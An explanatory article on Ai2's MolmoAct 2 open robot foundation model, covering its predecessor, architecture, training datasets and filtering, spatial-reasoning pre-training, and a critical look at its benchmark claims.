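# MolmoAct 2: Ai2's open foundation model for robots

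## What is MolmoAct 2, and what came before it?

MolmoAct 2 is an AI model that controls robot arms. It takes in camera images from the robot, the current positions of the robot's joints and a written instruction, such as a request to put a mug on a tray. It then produces the next second or so of movement. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit research institute in Seattle, released it on 5 May 2026 as the successor to MolmoAct, which came out nine months earlier.

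On the first day, Ai2 published the model's weights, which are the numbers a neural network learns in training, and a new dataset containing more than 720 hours of recordings of two robot arms working together. It released the training code, the remaining datasets and the recordings of its own tests on 28 May. According to Ai2's announcement, *MolmoAct 2* (2026), some teams in the field publish weights, fewer publish data and almost none publish enough for outsiders to improve on the work. The main rival in Ai2's comparisons, π0.5 from the company Physical Intelligence, has open weights but closed training data.

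Ai2 pitches the model for practical work. In its announcement, it argues that most robots still can't load a dishwasher or prepare test tubes for hours on end, and that such repetitive jobs are the hardest to staff. Jiafei Duan, one of the two lead authors, named wet laboratories, café tables and laundromats as possible settings in an interview for The AI Economy's *Ai2's MolmoAct 2 Steps Out of the Lab and Into the World*. Since early 2026, Le Cong's genome-engineering laboratory at Stanford has been trying the model on the routine parts of gene-editing experiments, such as carrying samples between stations. Ai2 reports that the laboratory sees "strong potential" but gives no success rates, so the pilot is weak evidence of reliability. The usage notes in Ai2's *MolmoAct2* model card are more cautious than the announcement, calling for an emergency stop, limits on speed and contact force,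 and human supervision.

The project's leadership changed shortly before the release. According to The AI Economy, principal investigator Ranjay Krishna and Ai2 chief executive Ali Farhadi left for Microsoft in March 2026, and Dieter Fox of the University of Washington now leads Ai2's robotics team.

### From language model to robot controller

MolmoAct 2 grew out of a vision-language model (VLM), a model that takes images and text and produces text. *MolmoAct Action Reasoning Models that can Reason in Space* (Lee, Duan and colleagues, 2025) describes three parts that most VLMs share. A vision encoder cuts the image into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. A connector converts those lists into the form that the language model accepts. The language model then processes them together with the words of the prompt as a sequence of tokens, each of which can represent a fragment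 of a word or a piece of an image. It learns by predicting the next token in a large collection of images and text.

A VLM can describe a mug or roughly plan how to lift it, but it can't control the robot's arm because its training hasn't taught it which movements the robot can make or how the robot responds to commands. A vision-language-action model (VLA) can also control the robot, and the simplest way to build one is to write movements as if they were text.

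A command to the SO-100, a low-cost hobby arm, consists of six numbers. For each number, the developers find the range between the 1st and 99th percentiles in their data, so that outliers don't stretch the scale, and divide that range into 256 equal bins. Each command then becomes six whole numbers from 0 to 255, and each of the 256 possible values has its own token. Training continues with the same next-token objective as before, but the correct continuation of an image and an instruction is now a movement. The first MolmoAct used this scheme, but MolmoAct 2 uses a more compact one.

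In imitation learning, a model learns to control a robot by copying human operators. An operator steers the robot through a task by remote control, which is called teleoperation, while a computer records the camera images and the operator's commands many times a second. Each recording is called a demonstration, or trajectory, and is labeled with a line of text that names the task. The model learns to reproduce the operator's commands from the images and the text.

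Text and pictures are plentiful on the web, but collecting an hour of robot demonstrations takes at least an hour of an operator's time and a robot's. *MolmoAct2 Action Reasoning Models for Real-World Deployment* (Fang, Duan and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on the new model, notes that starting from a VLM helps because knowledge from web data greatly reduces the need for robot data. The report also identifies a weakness in plain imitation. The right movement depends on how far away an object is, where there is free space and what is hidden behind what, but the training objective checks only the movement, so the model never has to make the geometry explicit. Ai2's work on "action reasoning" starts from this problem.

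An action chunk is a short run of future movements that the model predicts at once. In MolmoAct 2, a chunk covers one second, so it contains 30 commands for an arm that takes 30 a second and 15 for an arm that takes 15. The robot works through the chunk, and then the model receives new images and predicts another. Chunks let the robot make many movements each time the large model runs, but they also make it slower to react to surprises.

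An embodiment is a particular robot body, with its joints, gripper, cameras and control scheme. A command may be a target angle for every joint on one robot and a small shift of the hand from its current position on another. For a long time researchers designed a controller for each task. A single model for many robots is appealing largely because no laboratory has much data of its own, but laboratories together have a considerable amount. Open X-Embodiment, for example, pools recordings from dozens of robotics groups. A team with a new arm could also start from a model already trained on thousands of grasps and add a few dozen demonstrations of its own.

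So far, MolmoAct 2 runs without further training on only three set-ups: a rig with two YAM arms, the SO-100 or the related SO-101 arm, and a Franka research arm arranged as in DROID, a large public dataset. To run on any other robot, it first needs demonstrations and more training.

### The first MolmoAct

Ai2 released the original model on 12 August 2025. Ai2's *MolmoAct* (2025) introduced the term "action reasoning model" for it, meaning a VLA that works out something about three-dimensional space before it predicts a movement. Ai2 argued in the announcement that words describe space poorly, so a language model that plans in sentences has the same difficulty as a person learning a dance move from a written description. Some earlier robot models also reasoned before acting, but in language, typically by splitting a chore into subtasks. Lee and colleagues objected that this leaves out depth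 and the exact path of the hand, both of which matter for precise control.

MolmoAct had about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) and came in two versions, each built around a different language model of that size. For every decision, it produced three things in a fixed order.

It began with 100 depth tokens that together formed a coarse depth map of the scene. Each token was one of 128 codes. The training targets came from Depth Anything V2, a separate model that estimates distance from an ordinary photograph, so MolmoAct learned to infer depth from plain colour images.

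The model then produced a path of one to five points on the camera image, from the gripper's current position to where it should be at the end of the task. Ai2 created the training paths without hand labelling by running Molmo, its own VLM, on each frame of a recording with the prompt "point to the robot gripper" and connecting the points.

The action tokens came last. If $I$ is the image, $T$ the instruction, $d$ the depth tokens, $\tau$ the path and $a$ the action, the model's probability for the whole output factorises as

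$$p(d, \tau, a \mid I, T) = p(d \mid I, T)\; p(\tau \mid I, T, d)\; p(a \mid I, T, d, \tau).$$

Each factor depends on everything to the left of it, so the depth map and the path influence the movement. People could also inspect the intermediate steps. An operator could view the planned path before the arm moved, or draw a different one on the image for the model to follow.

The training data was modest by the standards of the field. Pre-training used 26.3 million samples from web data and three collections within Open X-Embodiment. π0, an earlier Physical Intelligence model, had used at least 903 million samples. Ai2 then added about 22 hours of its own data, made up of 10,689 trajectories averaging roughly seven seconds each. Five full-time operators recorded them on a single Franka arm. Of the trajectories, 7,730 show household chores in kitchens, bathrooms, bedrooms and living rooms,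 and the other 2,959 show simpler motions on a tabletop. Lee and colleagues report that collection took two months, but Ai2 gave the figure as three months in its 2026 announcement.

Pre-training MolmoAct also took less compute. The paper gives two figures, 9,200 and 9,700 GPU-hours, compared with 50,000 for Nvidia's GR00T N1.5. Lee and colleagues attribute this partly to their choice of action tokens. Earlier VLAs had assigned the 256 bins to unrelated tokens from the end of the vocabulary, while MolmoAct gave neighbouring bins similar symbols, so the order of the bins was partly in place before training began. The comparison with GR00T does not isolate the effect of that choice, because the two models also differ in their training data.

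MolmoAct averaged a 86.6% success rate on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of arm tasks. This was the highest rate in Lee and colleagues' LIBERO comparison, which included only models that, like MolmoAct, produce their output token by token. Fang and colleagues' later report lists π0, which generates continuous movements instead, at 94.2%. The gap makes it easier to see why Ai2 changed the architecture.

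The original model had two practical weaknesses, and the more serious was speed. Ai2 measured about 6.7 seconds per call in the LIBERO environment on an Nvidia H100, a data-centre processor. A model of this type generates tokens one after another, and it had to finish the whole depth map and path before it could produce the first action token. On LIBERO, Lee and colleagues had the arm carry out eight movements per call, which is 0.8 seconds of motion at the benchmark's ten commands a second. If Ai2's timing refers to the same eight-movement calls, the computing took about eight times as long as the movement it produced. This delay would make a real arm stop and start, although a simulator can pause until the computation finishes.

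The other difficulty was working with two arms. MolmoAct could set a table, lift a tray or fold a towel with a pair of Franka arms, but only after Lee and colleagues collected 50 demonstrations of each task and trained the model further on them. Ai2's own 22 hours of data had no examples of two arms working together.

### What changed in MolmoAct 2

Fang and colleagues present the new model as five changes to the old one:

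1. The backbone, meaning the VLM on which the robot model rests, is now Molmo2-ER, a version of Ai2's Molmo 2 with extra training on 3.3 million examples of spatial and physical reasoning.
2. There are three new robot datasets: the 720 hours of two-arm recordings, a filtered collection of SO-100 and SO-101 demonstrations from hobbyists and other users, and a filtered version of DROID.
3. A new action tokenizer, the component that turns movements into tokens, compresses a second of motion into a short sequence, and Ai2 has published the data it learned from.
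4. A separate network called the action expert now generates continuous movements, drawing on the internal state of the language model at every layer.
5. An optional depth-reasoning mode predicts new depth tokens only for the parts of the image that have changed since the last call.

The first MolmoAct performed spatial reasoning before every action. The standard MolmoAct 2 skips this step and goes from images and an instruction to movement without predicting a depth map, much as an ordinary VLA does. Only the MolmoAct2-Think variant predicts depth first. Skipping the step accounts for part of the speed-up over the first model, which Ai2 puts at up to 37-fold.

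MolmoAct 2 seems to have dropped the sketched path entirely. Fang and colleagues describe prompts for an action, a depth map, and a depth map followed by an action, but none for a path. Ai2's announcement still lists visual traces among the ways a user can guide the model, but the technical report does not test that ability. It is therefore safer to treat path-drawing as a documented feature of the 2025 model than of MolmoAct 2.

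MolmoAct 2 is also the smaller of the two. The figures in the technical report's appendix add up as follows:

| Part | Parameters | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Image encoder | 380 million | turns camera images into numerical features |
| Connector | 57 million | fits those features to the language model |
| Language model | 4.0 billion | combines images, instruction and robot state |
| Action expert | 621 million | generates the continuous movement |
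| Total | about 5.06 billion | |

About an eighth of the network is used only to produce motion. Most of the rest is a general language model, which is much smaller than the 7-billion-parameter models in the first MolmoAct.

### The released models

"MolmoAct 2" is the name of both a family of models and one model in it. Ai2 writes the name with a space in announcements and without one in file names. *MolmoAct2 Models*, Ai2's list of base models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, has four entries besides the tokenizer, and each corresponds to a stage of training. The family also includes versions for particular robots and benchmarks.

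| Model | Built from | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Molmo2-ER | Molmo 2 | answers questions about images and video; does not control a robot |
| MolmoAct2-Pretrain | Molmo2-ER | predicts movements as tokens; has no action expert |
| MolmoAct2 | MolmoAct2-Pretrain | generates continuous movements; general base for further training |
| MolmoAct2-Think | MolmoAct2-Pretrain | the same, with depth prediction before the movement |
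| MolmoAct2-BimanualYAM | MolmoAct2 | controls the two-arm YAM rig |
| MolmoAct2-DROID | MolmoAct2 | controls a Franka arm in the DROID set-up |
| MolmoAct2-SO100_101 | MolmoAct2 | controls the SO-100 and SO-101 hobby arms |
| MolmoAct2-LIBERO | MolmoAct2 | performs the simulated LIBERO tasks |

The Think model also has a LIBERO version, Ai2's *MolmoAct2-Think-LIBERO*. A later addition, *MolmoAct2-RoboDojo*, controls a pair of ARX X5 arms in the RoboDojo benchmark. It is an example of the intended use, which is to train the base model further for hardware that Ai2 did not cover.

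One of the main claims in Ai2's announcement is that two-arm skills are part of the base model and that users get them "out of the box". The base model's card, however, describes it as a foundation for further training rather than a ready-to-run controller, and directs anyone who wants to operate a robot to the specialised versions. In practice, a laboratory with two YAM arms would download MolmoAct2-BimanualYAM. Ai2 has already trained this version for a further 100,000 steps on recordings from that two-arm setup, so the laboratory can skip the task-by-task training that the first MolmoAct required.

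## What robot data was it trained on?

MolmoAct 2 learned to control robots mainly from three datasets, one for each set-up it can run without further training. Ai2 recorded the two-arm YAM data with outside help and built the other two datasets by filtering existing public recordings. The three datasets total about 1,230 hours of demonstrations.

| | Two-arm YAM | SO-100/101 | DROID |
|---|---|---|---|
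| Demonstrations | 34,500 | 38,059 | 74,604 |
| Hours | 720 | 184 | 329 |
| Average length | 75 seconds | 17 seconds | 16 seconds |
| Commands per second | 30 | mostly 30 | 15 |
| Origin | new recordings | 1,222 public datasets from 377 people | public research dataset |

The hours for DROID follow from the 17,758,044 frames that Fang and colleagues count, at 15 frames a second.

### The two-arm recordings

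YAM is short for "Yet Another Manipulator". The rig has two of these arms at a table, one overhead camera, and a close-up camera for each arm. Ai2 gathered the demonstrations over two months with Cortex AI, a robotics data company that later evaluated the finished model. The demonstrations cover more than 28 tasks from homes, factories and coffee shops, including folding clothes, untangling cables, clearing tables, scanning groceries and packing medication. Within each task, the objects, their positions and the scene vary.

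The average demonstration lasts 75 seconds, about ten times as long as the ones Ai2 recorded for the first MolmoAct. Longer recordings leave more time for fumbling, which a model trained by imitation also copies. The operators therefore had to limit how often they retried after a failure and how long the arms stood idle.

Idle time in the training data can teach the model to hold still when it sees a certain scene. Holding still doesn't change the scene, so the robot can get stuck. Retries are less clearly harmful, because a missed grasp followed by a good one shows the model how to recover. The rules allowed a limited amount of retrying.

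*MolmoAct2 · BimanualYAM Training Data*, an undated outside analysis of the released files, sorts their 737 sub-datasets into 18 families of tasks. Clearing tables, folding clothes and scanning account for about 48% of the 20,554 instructions it lists, though their share of the hours may differ.

None of the sub-datasets involves pouring. According to the same analysis, users should expect the model to fail at pouring without further training, even though its language model can interpret the word. That seems a fair guess for the two-arm rig, but the analysis covers only the YAM data and gives no success rate for pouring. Fang and colleagues do show pouring tea as one of the tasks the model can adapt to, presumably once given demonstrations.

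Outside developers have already trained a competing model, Physical Intelligence's π0.5, on part of this data. The model card *π0.5: YAM bimanual fine-tune on MolmoAct2 data* reports that they used 5,145 of the demonstrations, which contain 11.35 million frames. At 30 frames a second, that is an average of about 74 seconds per demonstration, close to the average for Ai2's full set.

### Is it the largest open two-arm dataset?

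Near the top of its announcement, Ai2 calls the YAM set the largest open-source two-arm *tabletop* dataset ever published. It omits the word "tabletop" further down and in the summary of the technical report.

The comparison in the report's appendix supports only the narrower claim. Fang and colleagues compare the YAM set with five earlier collections, all of them tabletop, using the number of recordings for most of them. The largest open one, from the Japanese research institute AIST, has 10,000 recordings. The training data for Google's ALOHA Unleashed has 26,000 but is closed. The YAM set has 34,500, more than either.

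The appendix leaves out AgiBot World, a 2025 dataset that Chinese developers recorded on wheeled, two-armed robots. *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (Allshire, Singh and colleagues, 2026) lists the dataset at 3,000 hours, about four times the size of the YAM set, and the robot at $30,000. That price is a good reason for a small laboratory to prefer Ai2's data, but AgiBot World's size means that Ai2's broader claim was already wrong when Ai2 made it.

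The narrower claim held for about a month, until Allshire and colleagues at UC Berkeley, MIT, Amazon and elsewhere presented ABC-130K in June 2026. It contains 134,806 demonstrations of 195 tasks on an inexpensive two-arm robot. Its 3,553 hours are almost five times the YAM set's total, and it covers about seven times as many tasks. The tasks are similar, such as folding boxes and loading a dish rack on a table, and the group names MolmoAct 2's data as the closest to its own.

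One caption in the paper lists the full ABC package as a future release, but the text describes the dataset itself as already public. On that basis, neither version of Ai2's claim still holds.

### Recordings from hobbyists

For the SO-100 and SO-101 arms, Ai2 drew on demonstrations that owners had recorded and shared through LeRobot, Hugging Face's open robotics platform. The average contribution was only about 31 recordings. Contributors used one to four cameras, placed wherever they liked.

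The main appeal of this data is its variety. A single laboratory tends to film the same tables from the same angles, whereas these recordings come from 377 people with their own rooms, objects and lighting. But nobody checked the recordings in a consistent way, and some have labels, such as "lerobot_test", that don't indicate the task.

Ai2 filtered the data in four steps. It discarded datasets with missing fields or corrupt values, then removed those that looked like evaluations, in which a model typically controls the arm instead of a person. It then checked that the licence and software version were suitable, and finally ran an automatic quality test called TOPReward.

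Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, start from a VLM that has had no special training for the job. They show it a video of a robot, state that the robot completes a given task, and ask whether the statement is true. They don't use the written answer. Instead, they read off the probability that the model assigns to the word "True" and take its logarithm:

$$r = \log p(\text{True} \mid \text{video}, \text{instruction}).$$

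The score is zero when the model is certain and becomes more negative as it becomes less certain. Using the probability avoids asking the model to estimate progress as a percentage, which open VLMs do poorly.

For 150 successful recordings from LeRobot, the average score was −1.68 (a "True" probability of about 19%) with the correct instruction and −5.04 (about 0.6%) with an instruction from another task. Because even a good recording can get a probability well below 50%, Ai2 set the threshold at the average score of a collection of datasets that people had checked and found to be good. It then averaged the scores of three recordings from each of 1,660 candidate datasets and removed the 438 that fell below the threshold, leaving 1,222.

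There is decent evidence that such scores can distinguish successes from failures. Chen and colleagues tested them on 279 LeRobot recordings, 129 of which showed failures. The method ranked a random success above a random failure about 94% of the time with an 8-billion-parameter VLM and 97% with a 32-billion-parameter one. For this test they combined the answers to several prompts, so the figures may not apply exactly to Ai2's filter. The results also depend a good deal on the VLM. On a related test of tracking progress through a task, Qwen3-VL-8B did much better than Ai2's own Molmo2-8B.

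Chen and colleagues also used the scores in training. They took a π0 model already trained on 200 hours of SO-100 data and trained it further on 50 demonstrations for each of six tasks. In one version, they gave more weight to moments when the score rose. Over ten trials per task, with partial credit, the weighted version averaged 68% and the ordinary version 48%, and the weighted version did better on all six tasks. This suggests that the score is useful for selecting data, though weighting moments within a demonstration differs from discarding whole datasets.

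Ai2's filter is much coarser. It keeps or drops an entire dataset based on three recordings, so it can keep failed attempts in a mostly good dataset and discard good attempts in a bad one. Because the threshold is an average, some of the datasets that people had approved would probably fail it, yet almost three-quarters of the candidates passed. Either most of the hobbyists' data was already good or the score only weakly separates good datasets from ordinary ones.

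Chen and colleagues add that the scores become unreliable when a task involves small objects or precise alignment, because the VLM can't distinguish a nearly finished task from a finished one. The filter is close to an in-house tool, since Shirui Chen, the lead author of the TOPReward paper, also led the work on Ai2's SO-100/101 dataset.

### DROID without the failures and pauses

DROID comes from research laboratories that used the same Franka set-up in many different places. The original release includes failed attempts and stretches where the arm is idle. Ai2 cleaned it up using annotations that other researchers had published alongside the dataset. One set supplies extra instructions, usually three for each successful recording. The other marks idle frames, which let Ai2 keep only unbroken stretches of movement lasting at least one second, the length of an action chunk.

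The filter behind what Fang and colleagues call "quality-filtered" DROID data removes failures and pauses, but it does little to separate skilful demonstrations from clumsy ones that eventually worked. It keeps 74,604 of DROID's roughly 75,000 successful recordings. Allshire and colleagues consider the data high-quality but describe the tasks as mostly single-step pick-and-place, which fits the recordings' average length of 16 seconds.

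Ai2 added four smaller robot datasets. BC-Z, BridgeData V2 and RT-1 come from the Open X-Embodiment collection, and Ai2 had recorded the fourth for the first MolmoAct. The three Open X-Embodiment sets add Google's robot and the small WidowX arm. Their commands move the hand relative to its current position, whereas the YAM, SO-100/101 and DROID data gives a target angle for each joint.

### New labels for old recordings

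The 34,500 YAM demonstrations originally had only 34 different instructions, so about a thousand recordings shared each one on average. A model trained on such labels can match each instruction to a task without learning what the words mean. It can also ignore the instruction when the image makes the task clear, as when a table has groceries and a scanner on it.

Ai2 used Qwen3.5-27B, an open VLM from the Chinese company Alibaba, to write new instructions. For each recording, Ai2 gave Qwen the original label and 12 evenly spaced frames from every working camera. Ai2 prompted it to write a command covering everything the arm did, with attention to the colours and positions of the objects, and to check the wrist camera before describing anything as grasped, since a robot may only be pushing an object. Ai2 chose a random length of 5 to 25 words for each instruction so that MolmoAct 2 would not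 learn only one style of request.

| Dataset | Different instructions before | Different instructions after |
|---|---|---|
| Two-arm YAM | 34 | 11,448 |
| SO-100/101 | 707 | 16,205 |
| DROID | 49,623 | 55,905 |
| BridgeData V2 | 19,973 | 35,096 |
| RT-1 | 598 | 16,729 |
| BC-Z | 104 | 9,981 |
| First MolmoAct | 134 | 2,959 |
| All together | 71,121 | 146,485 |

The number of different instructions roughly doubled, but the increase was uneven. DROID gained only about 13% because its labels were already varied. More than half of the increase came from the four smaller datasets, which make up a tenth of the robot training. The most important change is in the YAM data, where only about three recordings now share each instruction.

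The instruction count for the SO-100/101 dataset is uncertain, because Fang and colleagues give 12,818 distinct instructions elsewhere in their appendix. The percentages beside the higher count imply about 47,000 recordings, well above the final 38,059, so Ai2 may have counted the instructions before it finished filtering. The order of relabelling and filtering would also affect the results of the quality test. TOPReward evaluates a video against its instruction, so a clean demonstration labelled "lerobot_test" would probably fail until someone gave it a better label.

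In principle, the new labels should make the model rely more on language. If the instruction names a blue cup on the left, those words now help predict where the arm will go, so training encourages the model to connect them with what it sees. It should then be better at following rephrased requests and choosing the right object from several. The labels can't teach it new movements, because the recordings haven't changed.

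The instructions are also less varied than their count suggests. *MolmoAct2 · BimanualYAM Training Data*, which gives nearly the same total for the YAM set (11,451), finds that most of the variety comes from the colours and names of objects. The instructions use few verbs, mainly "place", "pick up", "fold", "grasp" and "put". In the toy-handling family, 92% of the listed instructions are distinct, compared with only 21% for charging devices.

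Some of the new labels are probably wrong. Twelve frames from a 75-second recording are about seven seconds apart, so a quick grasp can easily fall between two of them. Fang and colleagues ran ablations, experiments that change one part of the system at a time, but none tested the new labels, the filters or the proportions of the datasets. The relabelling plausibly helped, but they didn't measure whether it did.

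In the last stage of training, the released YAM and SO-100/101 versions learned from the new instructions, but the DROID version went back to the original ones because Ai2 wanted a fair comparison with other models trained on DROID.

### The training mixture

During pre-training, 90% of the examples came from robots. The YAM, SO-100/101 and DROID sets each supplied 27% of all examples, although they differ greatly in size, and the four smaller sets together supplied 9%. The other 10% were images, video and text, which help the model keep its general knowledge while it learns to control robots.

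Dividing each share by the hours in the dataset shows how heavily the training used an hour of recording:

| Dataset | Share of all examples | Hours | Use of each hour, compared with YAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-arm YAM | 27% | 720 | 1 |
| DROID | 27% | 329 | 2.2 |
| SO-100/101 | 27% | 184 | 3.9 |

Training thus used an average hour of the hobbyists' SO-100/101 data about four times as often as an hour of the YAM data, which Ai2 had collected under strict rules. If Ai2 had sampled every hour equally, the YAM set would have made up 58% of the examples from the three main sets and the SO-100/101 set only 15%. Equal shares keep the two-arm YAM rig from dominating the training data. They also repeat any mistakes in the SO-100/101 data more often, so it matters more whether the filter, which assessed each dataset from three recordings, caught them.

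The YAM and SO-100/101 sets have similar numbers of demonstrations, so training used the average YAM demonstration slightly more often than the average SO-100/101 one. The fourfold difference arises because the YAM demonstrations are much longer.

These proportions matter most to people who train the base model for their own robot. Each version for one of the three supported robots finished its training on that robot's data alone.

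## How was its vision-language model taught to reason about space?

MolmoAct 2 learns to move from robot recordings, but that training starts with whatever understanding of space its vision-language model already has. Ai2 therefore built Molmo2-ER before introducing any robot commands. "ER" stands for "embodied reasoning", which means reasoning about a physical scene in which a robot or person has to act.

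### What web images leave out

Most web captions describe what a picture shows, but they rarely give the distance from a mug to the edge of the table or mention the empty part of a shelf. Web photos also tend to stand alone, so a model gets little practice at recognising the same object from a second angle. A robot needs to judge distances, find empty space and recognise objects from different angles to put a mug on a tray. The two-arm YAM rig also has to match the views from three cameras on different sides.

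Molmo 2 was good at pointing to objects but poor at reasoning about space. Fang and colleagues tested it alongside ten models from other developers. It beat all ten on Point-Bench, a test of pointing to things in an image, with 76.9 out of 100. But it had the lowest score on two other tests. It scored 18.0 on Where2Place, where a model has to point to a free spot that fits a description, and 26.1 on VSI-Bench, which covers distances, sizes and layouts in videos of rooms.

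### The added examples

Spatial questions are easy to produce in bulk when the layout of a scene is already recorded. A simulator stores the position of every object, so a program can fill in a question template and compute the answer. The same method works for real rooms that someone has scanned and labelled in 3D. Most of Ai2's spatial examples come from public datasets that other researchers built in these ways. A small number also contain reasoning steps written by a language model.

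| Type | Examples | Invented question of this type |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about an image | 1.3 million | How far is the mug from the edge of the table? |
| Pointing | 780,000 | Point to an empty spot to the left of the plate. |
| Object detection | 100,000 | Where in the image are the spoons? |
| Questions about a video | 703,000 | The drawer is open. What should the robot do next to put the spoon away? |
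| Several images or viewpoints | 700,000 | Which cup in the second photo is the red one from the first? |
| Abstract scenes | 150,000 | Is the ball on the toy car's own left? |

These counts add up to about 3.7 million, but Fang and colleagues give the total as 3.3 million and don't explain the difference. Their total is more likely to be wrong than the counts by type, which match the sizes they list for individual datasets.

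The largest group mixes several kinds of question. SAT, a dataset from simulated scenes, covers what changes when the viewer moves, such as whether a chair will be on the left after a turn to the right. RefSpatial supplies 250,000 multiple-choice questions and another 250,000 with the reasoning written out. VST-P concentrates on measurements, and its developers had to deal with a basic ambiguity in photographs. An object of height $H$ at distance $Z$ appears

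$$h = \frac{fH}{Z}$$

pixels tall, where $f$ is the focal length of the camera in pixels. If $f$ is unknown, a mug close to a wide-angle lens can look the same size as a mug far from a telephoto lens. VST-P's developers convert every image to the view of one virtual camera, which fixes $f$ and makes apparent size a consistent clue to distance.

For video, Ai2 combined simulated walks through rooms with RoboVQA, in which people annotated long recordings of physical tasks. RoboVQA covers planning, possible actions and what will happen next. The multi-image examples include pairs of first-person and third-person views, similar to those from a robot's wrist camera and a camera beside the table.

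The abstract group uses simple computer-generated scenes. One of its two datasets, GRiD-3D, deals with whether a phrase like "left of the car" means the car's left or the viewer's. The car's left may be on the right of the picture, and ordinary labels rarely distinguish the two.

Ai2 sampled some kinds of examples more heavily than others. Pointing and questions about an image each make up 11% of the mixture, although there are far fewer pointing examples. Fang and colleagues say they sampled pointing more heavily because it is "our primary action interface". That description fits the first MolmoAct, with its sketched paths, better than MolmoAct 2, which seems to have dropped them. Any benefit from the pointing data therefore probably comes indirectly, through what the network learned about locations from training on it.

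### Two stages of training

A network trained only on spatial data tends to lose older skills, because the updates that improve its spatial answers can overwrite what it used to write captions or answer general questions. The safest remedy would have been to repeat Molmo 2's whole training with the spatial data added. To avoid that much training, Ai2 used a shorter recipe that Fang and colleagues call "specialize-then-rehearse".

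In the first stage, Ai2 trained the 4-billion-parameter version of Molmo 2 for 20,000 steps, almost entirely on the spatial examples. It added 8% plain text from Tulu-3, its collection for training language models, to preserve the model's language ability. Each step used 64 sequences of up to 4,200 tokens, spread over 16 H100 processors. According to Fang and colleagues, pointing, video questions and reasoning across images all improved sharply during this stage, but they don't give scores.

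The second stage lasted 1,500 steps, or 7% of the total. It brought back Molmo 2's earlier training data, including captions, general questions about images, object tracking and pointing examples. Ai2 raised the maximum sequence length to 16,384 tokens because some of the old examples contain long videos or many images. This rehearsal of old data protects the general abilities that the first stage put at risk. A robot still needs them when someone asks for an object that never appeared in the spatial data.

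Text kept its 8% share in this stage. If $p$ is the spatial portion of the remaining 92%, the mixture is

$$0.08\ \text{text} \;+\; 0.92\,p\ \text{spatial} \;+\; 0.92\,(1-p)\ \text{general}.$$

Ai2 tried $p$ = 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and chose 0.5, which gives 46% spatial data and 46% general data. Fang and colleagues report that this was the best trade-off between the spatial benchmarks and Molmo 2's general ones. They don't publish the scores for the four mixtures or Molmo2-ER's results on the general benchmarks, so readers can't tell how much spatial skill Ai2 gave up by choosing 0.5 over 0.7, or how well the rehearsal worked.

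Ai2 picked the mixture partly by its scores on the same 13 benchmarks it then used to compare Molmo2-ER with rivals. Choosing among four options can't inflate the results by much, but it gives Molmo2-ER a slight advantage that the rivals didn't have.

Ai2 kept the 46:46:8 split for the images, video and text that it mixed into robot pre-training. This material was a tenth of the pre-training examples, so spatial questions made up about 4.6% of the total.

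### Results on 13 benchmarks

Molmo2-ER averages 63.8, 17 points above Molmo 2's 46.8. The runner-up is Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 Thinking, a closed model specialised for robotics, at 61.3. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-VL-8B follows at 61.0, and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 57.9. Molmo2-ER's score is strong for a model of about 4.4 billion parameters, roughly half the size of Qwen3-VL-8B.

| Benchmark | Molmo 2 | Molmo2-ER | Best open-weight rival | Best closed rival |
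|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Bench | 76.9 | 77.3 | 64.2 | 73.3 |
| RefSpatial | 52.5 | 52.5 | 49.5 | 48.5 |
| RoboSpatial, pointing | 13.9 | 32.0 | 62.3 | 31.1 |
| Where2Place | 18.0 | 54.0 | 63.0 | 59.0 |
| BLINK | 50.8 | 72.5 | 66.6 | 71.3 |
| CV-Bench | 64.4 | 87.8 | 85.8 | 86.1 |
| ERQA | 46.3 | 46.8 | 41.5 | 59.0 |
| EmbSpatial | 67.0 | 78.8 | 78.2 | 81.5 |
| MindCube | 37.6 | 57.0 | 45.6 | 59.2 |
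| RoboSpatial, questions | 57.9 | 73.4 | 73.7 | 79.3 |
| SAT | 50.0 | 78.0 | 70.0 | 86.7 |
| OpenEQA | 46.9 | 44.7 | 49.3 | 64.4 |
| VSI-Bench | 26.1 | 74.5 | 63.3 | 52.9 |

Fang and colleagues write that Molmo2-ER outperforms both the open-weight models and the strongest closed ones on 9 of the 13 benchmarks. Their scores support this only for the open-weight models, and only if a tie with Molmo 2 on RefSpatial counts as first place. Among all the models compared, Molmo2-ER comes first on five benchmarks: Point-Bench, BLINK, CV-Bench, VSI-Bench and, counting the tie, RefSpatial. GPT-5 beats it on ERQA, EmbSpatial, MindCube, SAT and OpenEQA. Molmo2-ER does beat Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 Thinking on nine, which may be how the broader claim arose.

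Molmo2-ER's weakest result is in locating free space, a skill that robots need. The extra training more than doubled Molmo 2's score on RoboSpatial's pointing questions, but Molmo2-ER still finished 30 points behind Qwen3-VL-4B, an open-weight model of about the same size. Qwen3-VL-4B also leads by 9 points on Where2Place.

### Training data and tests from the same source

Four of the benchmarks are closely related to datasets used in training. SAT and RefSpatial each supplied both training examples and a test. RoboPoint, which provided 700,000 pointing examples, comes from the same paper as the Where2Place benchmark. VSI-590K, which provided 500,000 image and video examples, shares several authors with the VSI-Bench benchmark. Ai2 also used a simulated dataset called SIMS-VSI.

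Training examples from the same source as a test often share its phrasing, types of scene and answer format, so they prepare a model for that particular test as well as for the underlying skill. There is no sign that Ai2 trained Molmo2-ER on the test questions themselves, which developers normally keep separate, but Fang and colleagues don't describe a check for overlap.

The four related tests rose by an average of 28 points over Molmo 2, compared with 12 points for the other nine. They account for about half of the total improvement. VSI-Bench alone rose by 48 points, from last place to first. Leaving out the related tests changes the comparison as follows:

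| Average score | Molmo 2 | Molmo2-ER | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 Thinking | Qwen3-VL-8B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 13 benchmarks | 46.8 | 63.8 | 61.3 | 61.0 | 57.9 |
| Without VSI-Bench | 48.5 | 62.9 | 62.6 | 60.8 | 58.3 |
| Without all four | 51.3 | 63.4 | 63.0 | 61.0 | 61.4 |

Molmo2-ER still leads, but its margin over Google's model shrinks from 2.5 points to less than half a point, which is too small to mean much. The improvement over Molmo 2 is more robust. Scores rose by 22 points on BLINK and 12 on EmbSpatial, and neither benchmark has a training set of the same name.

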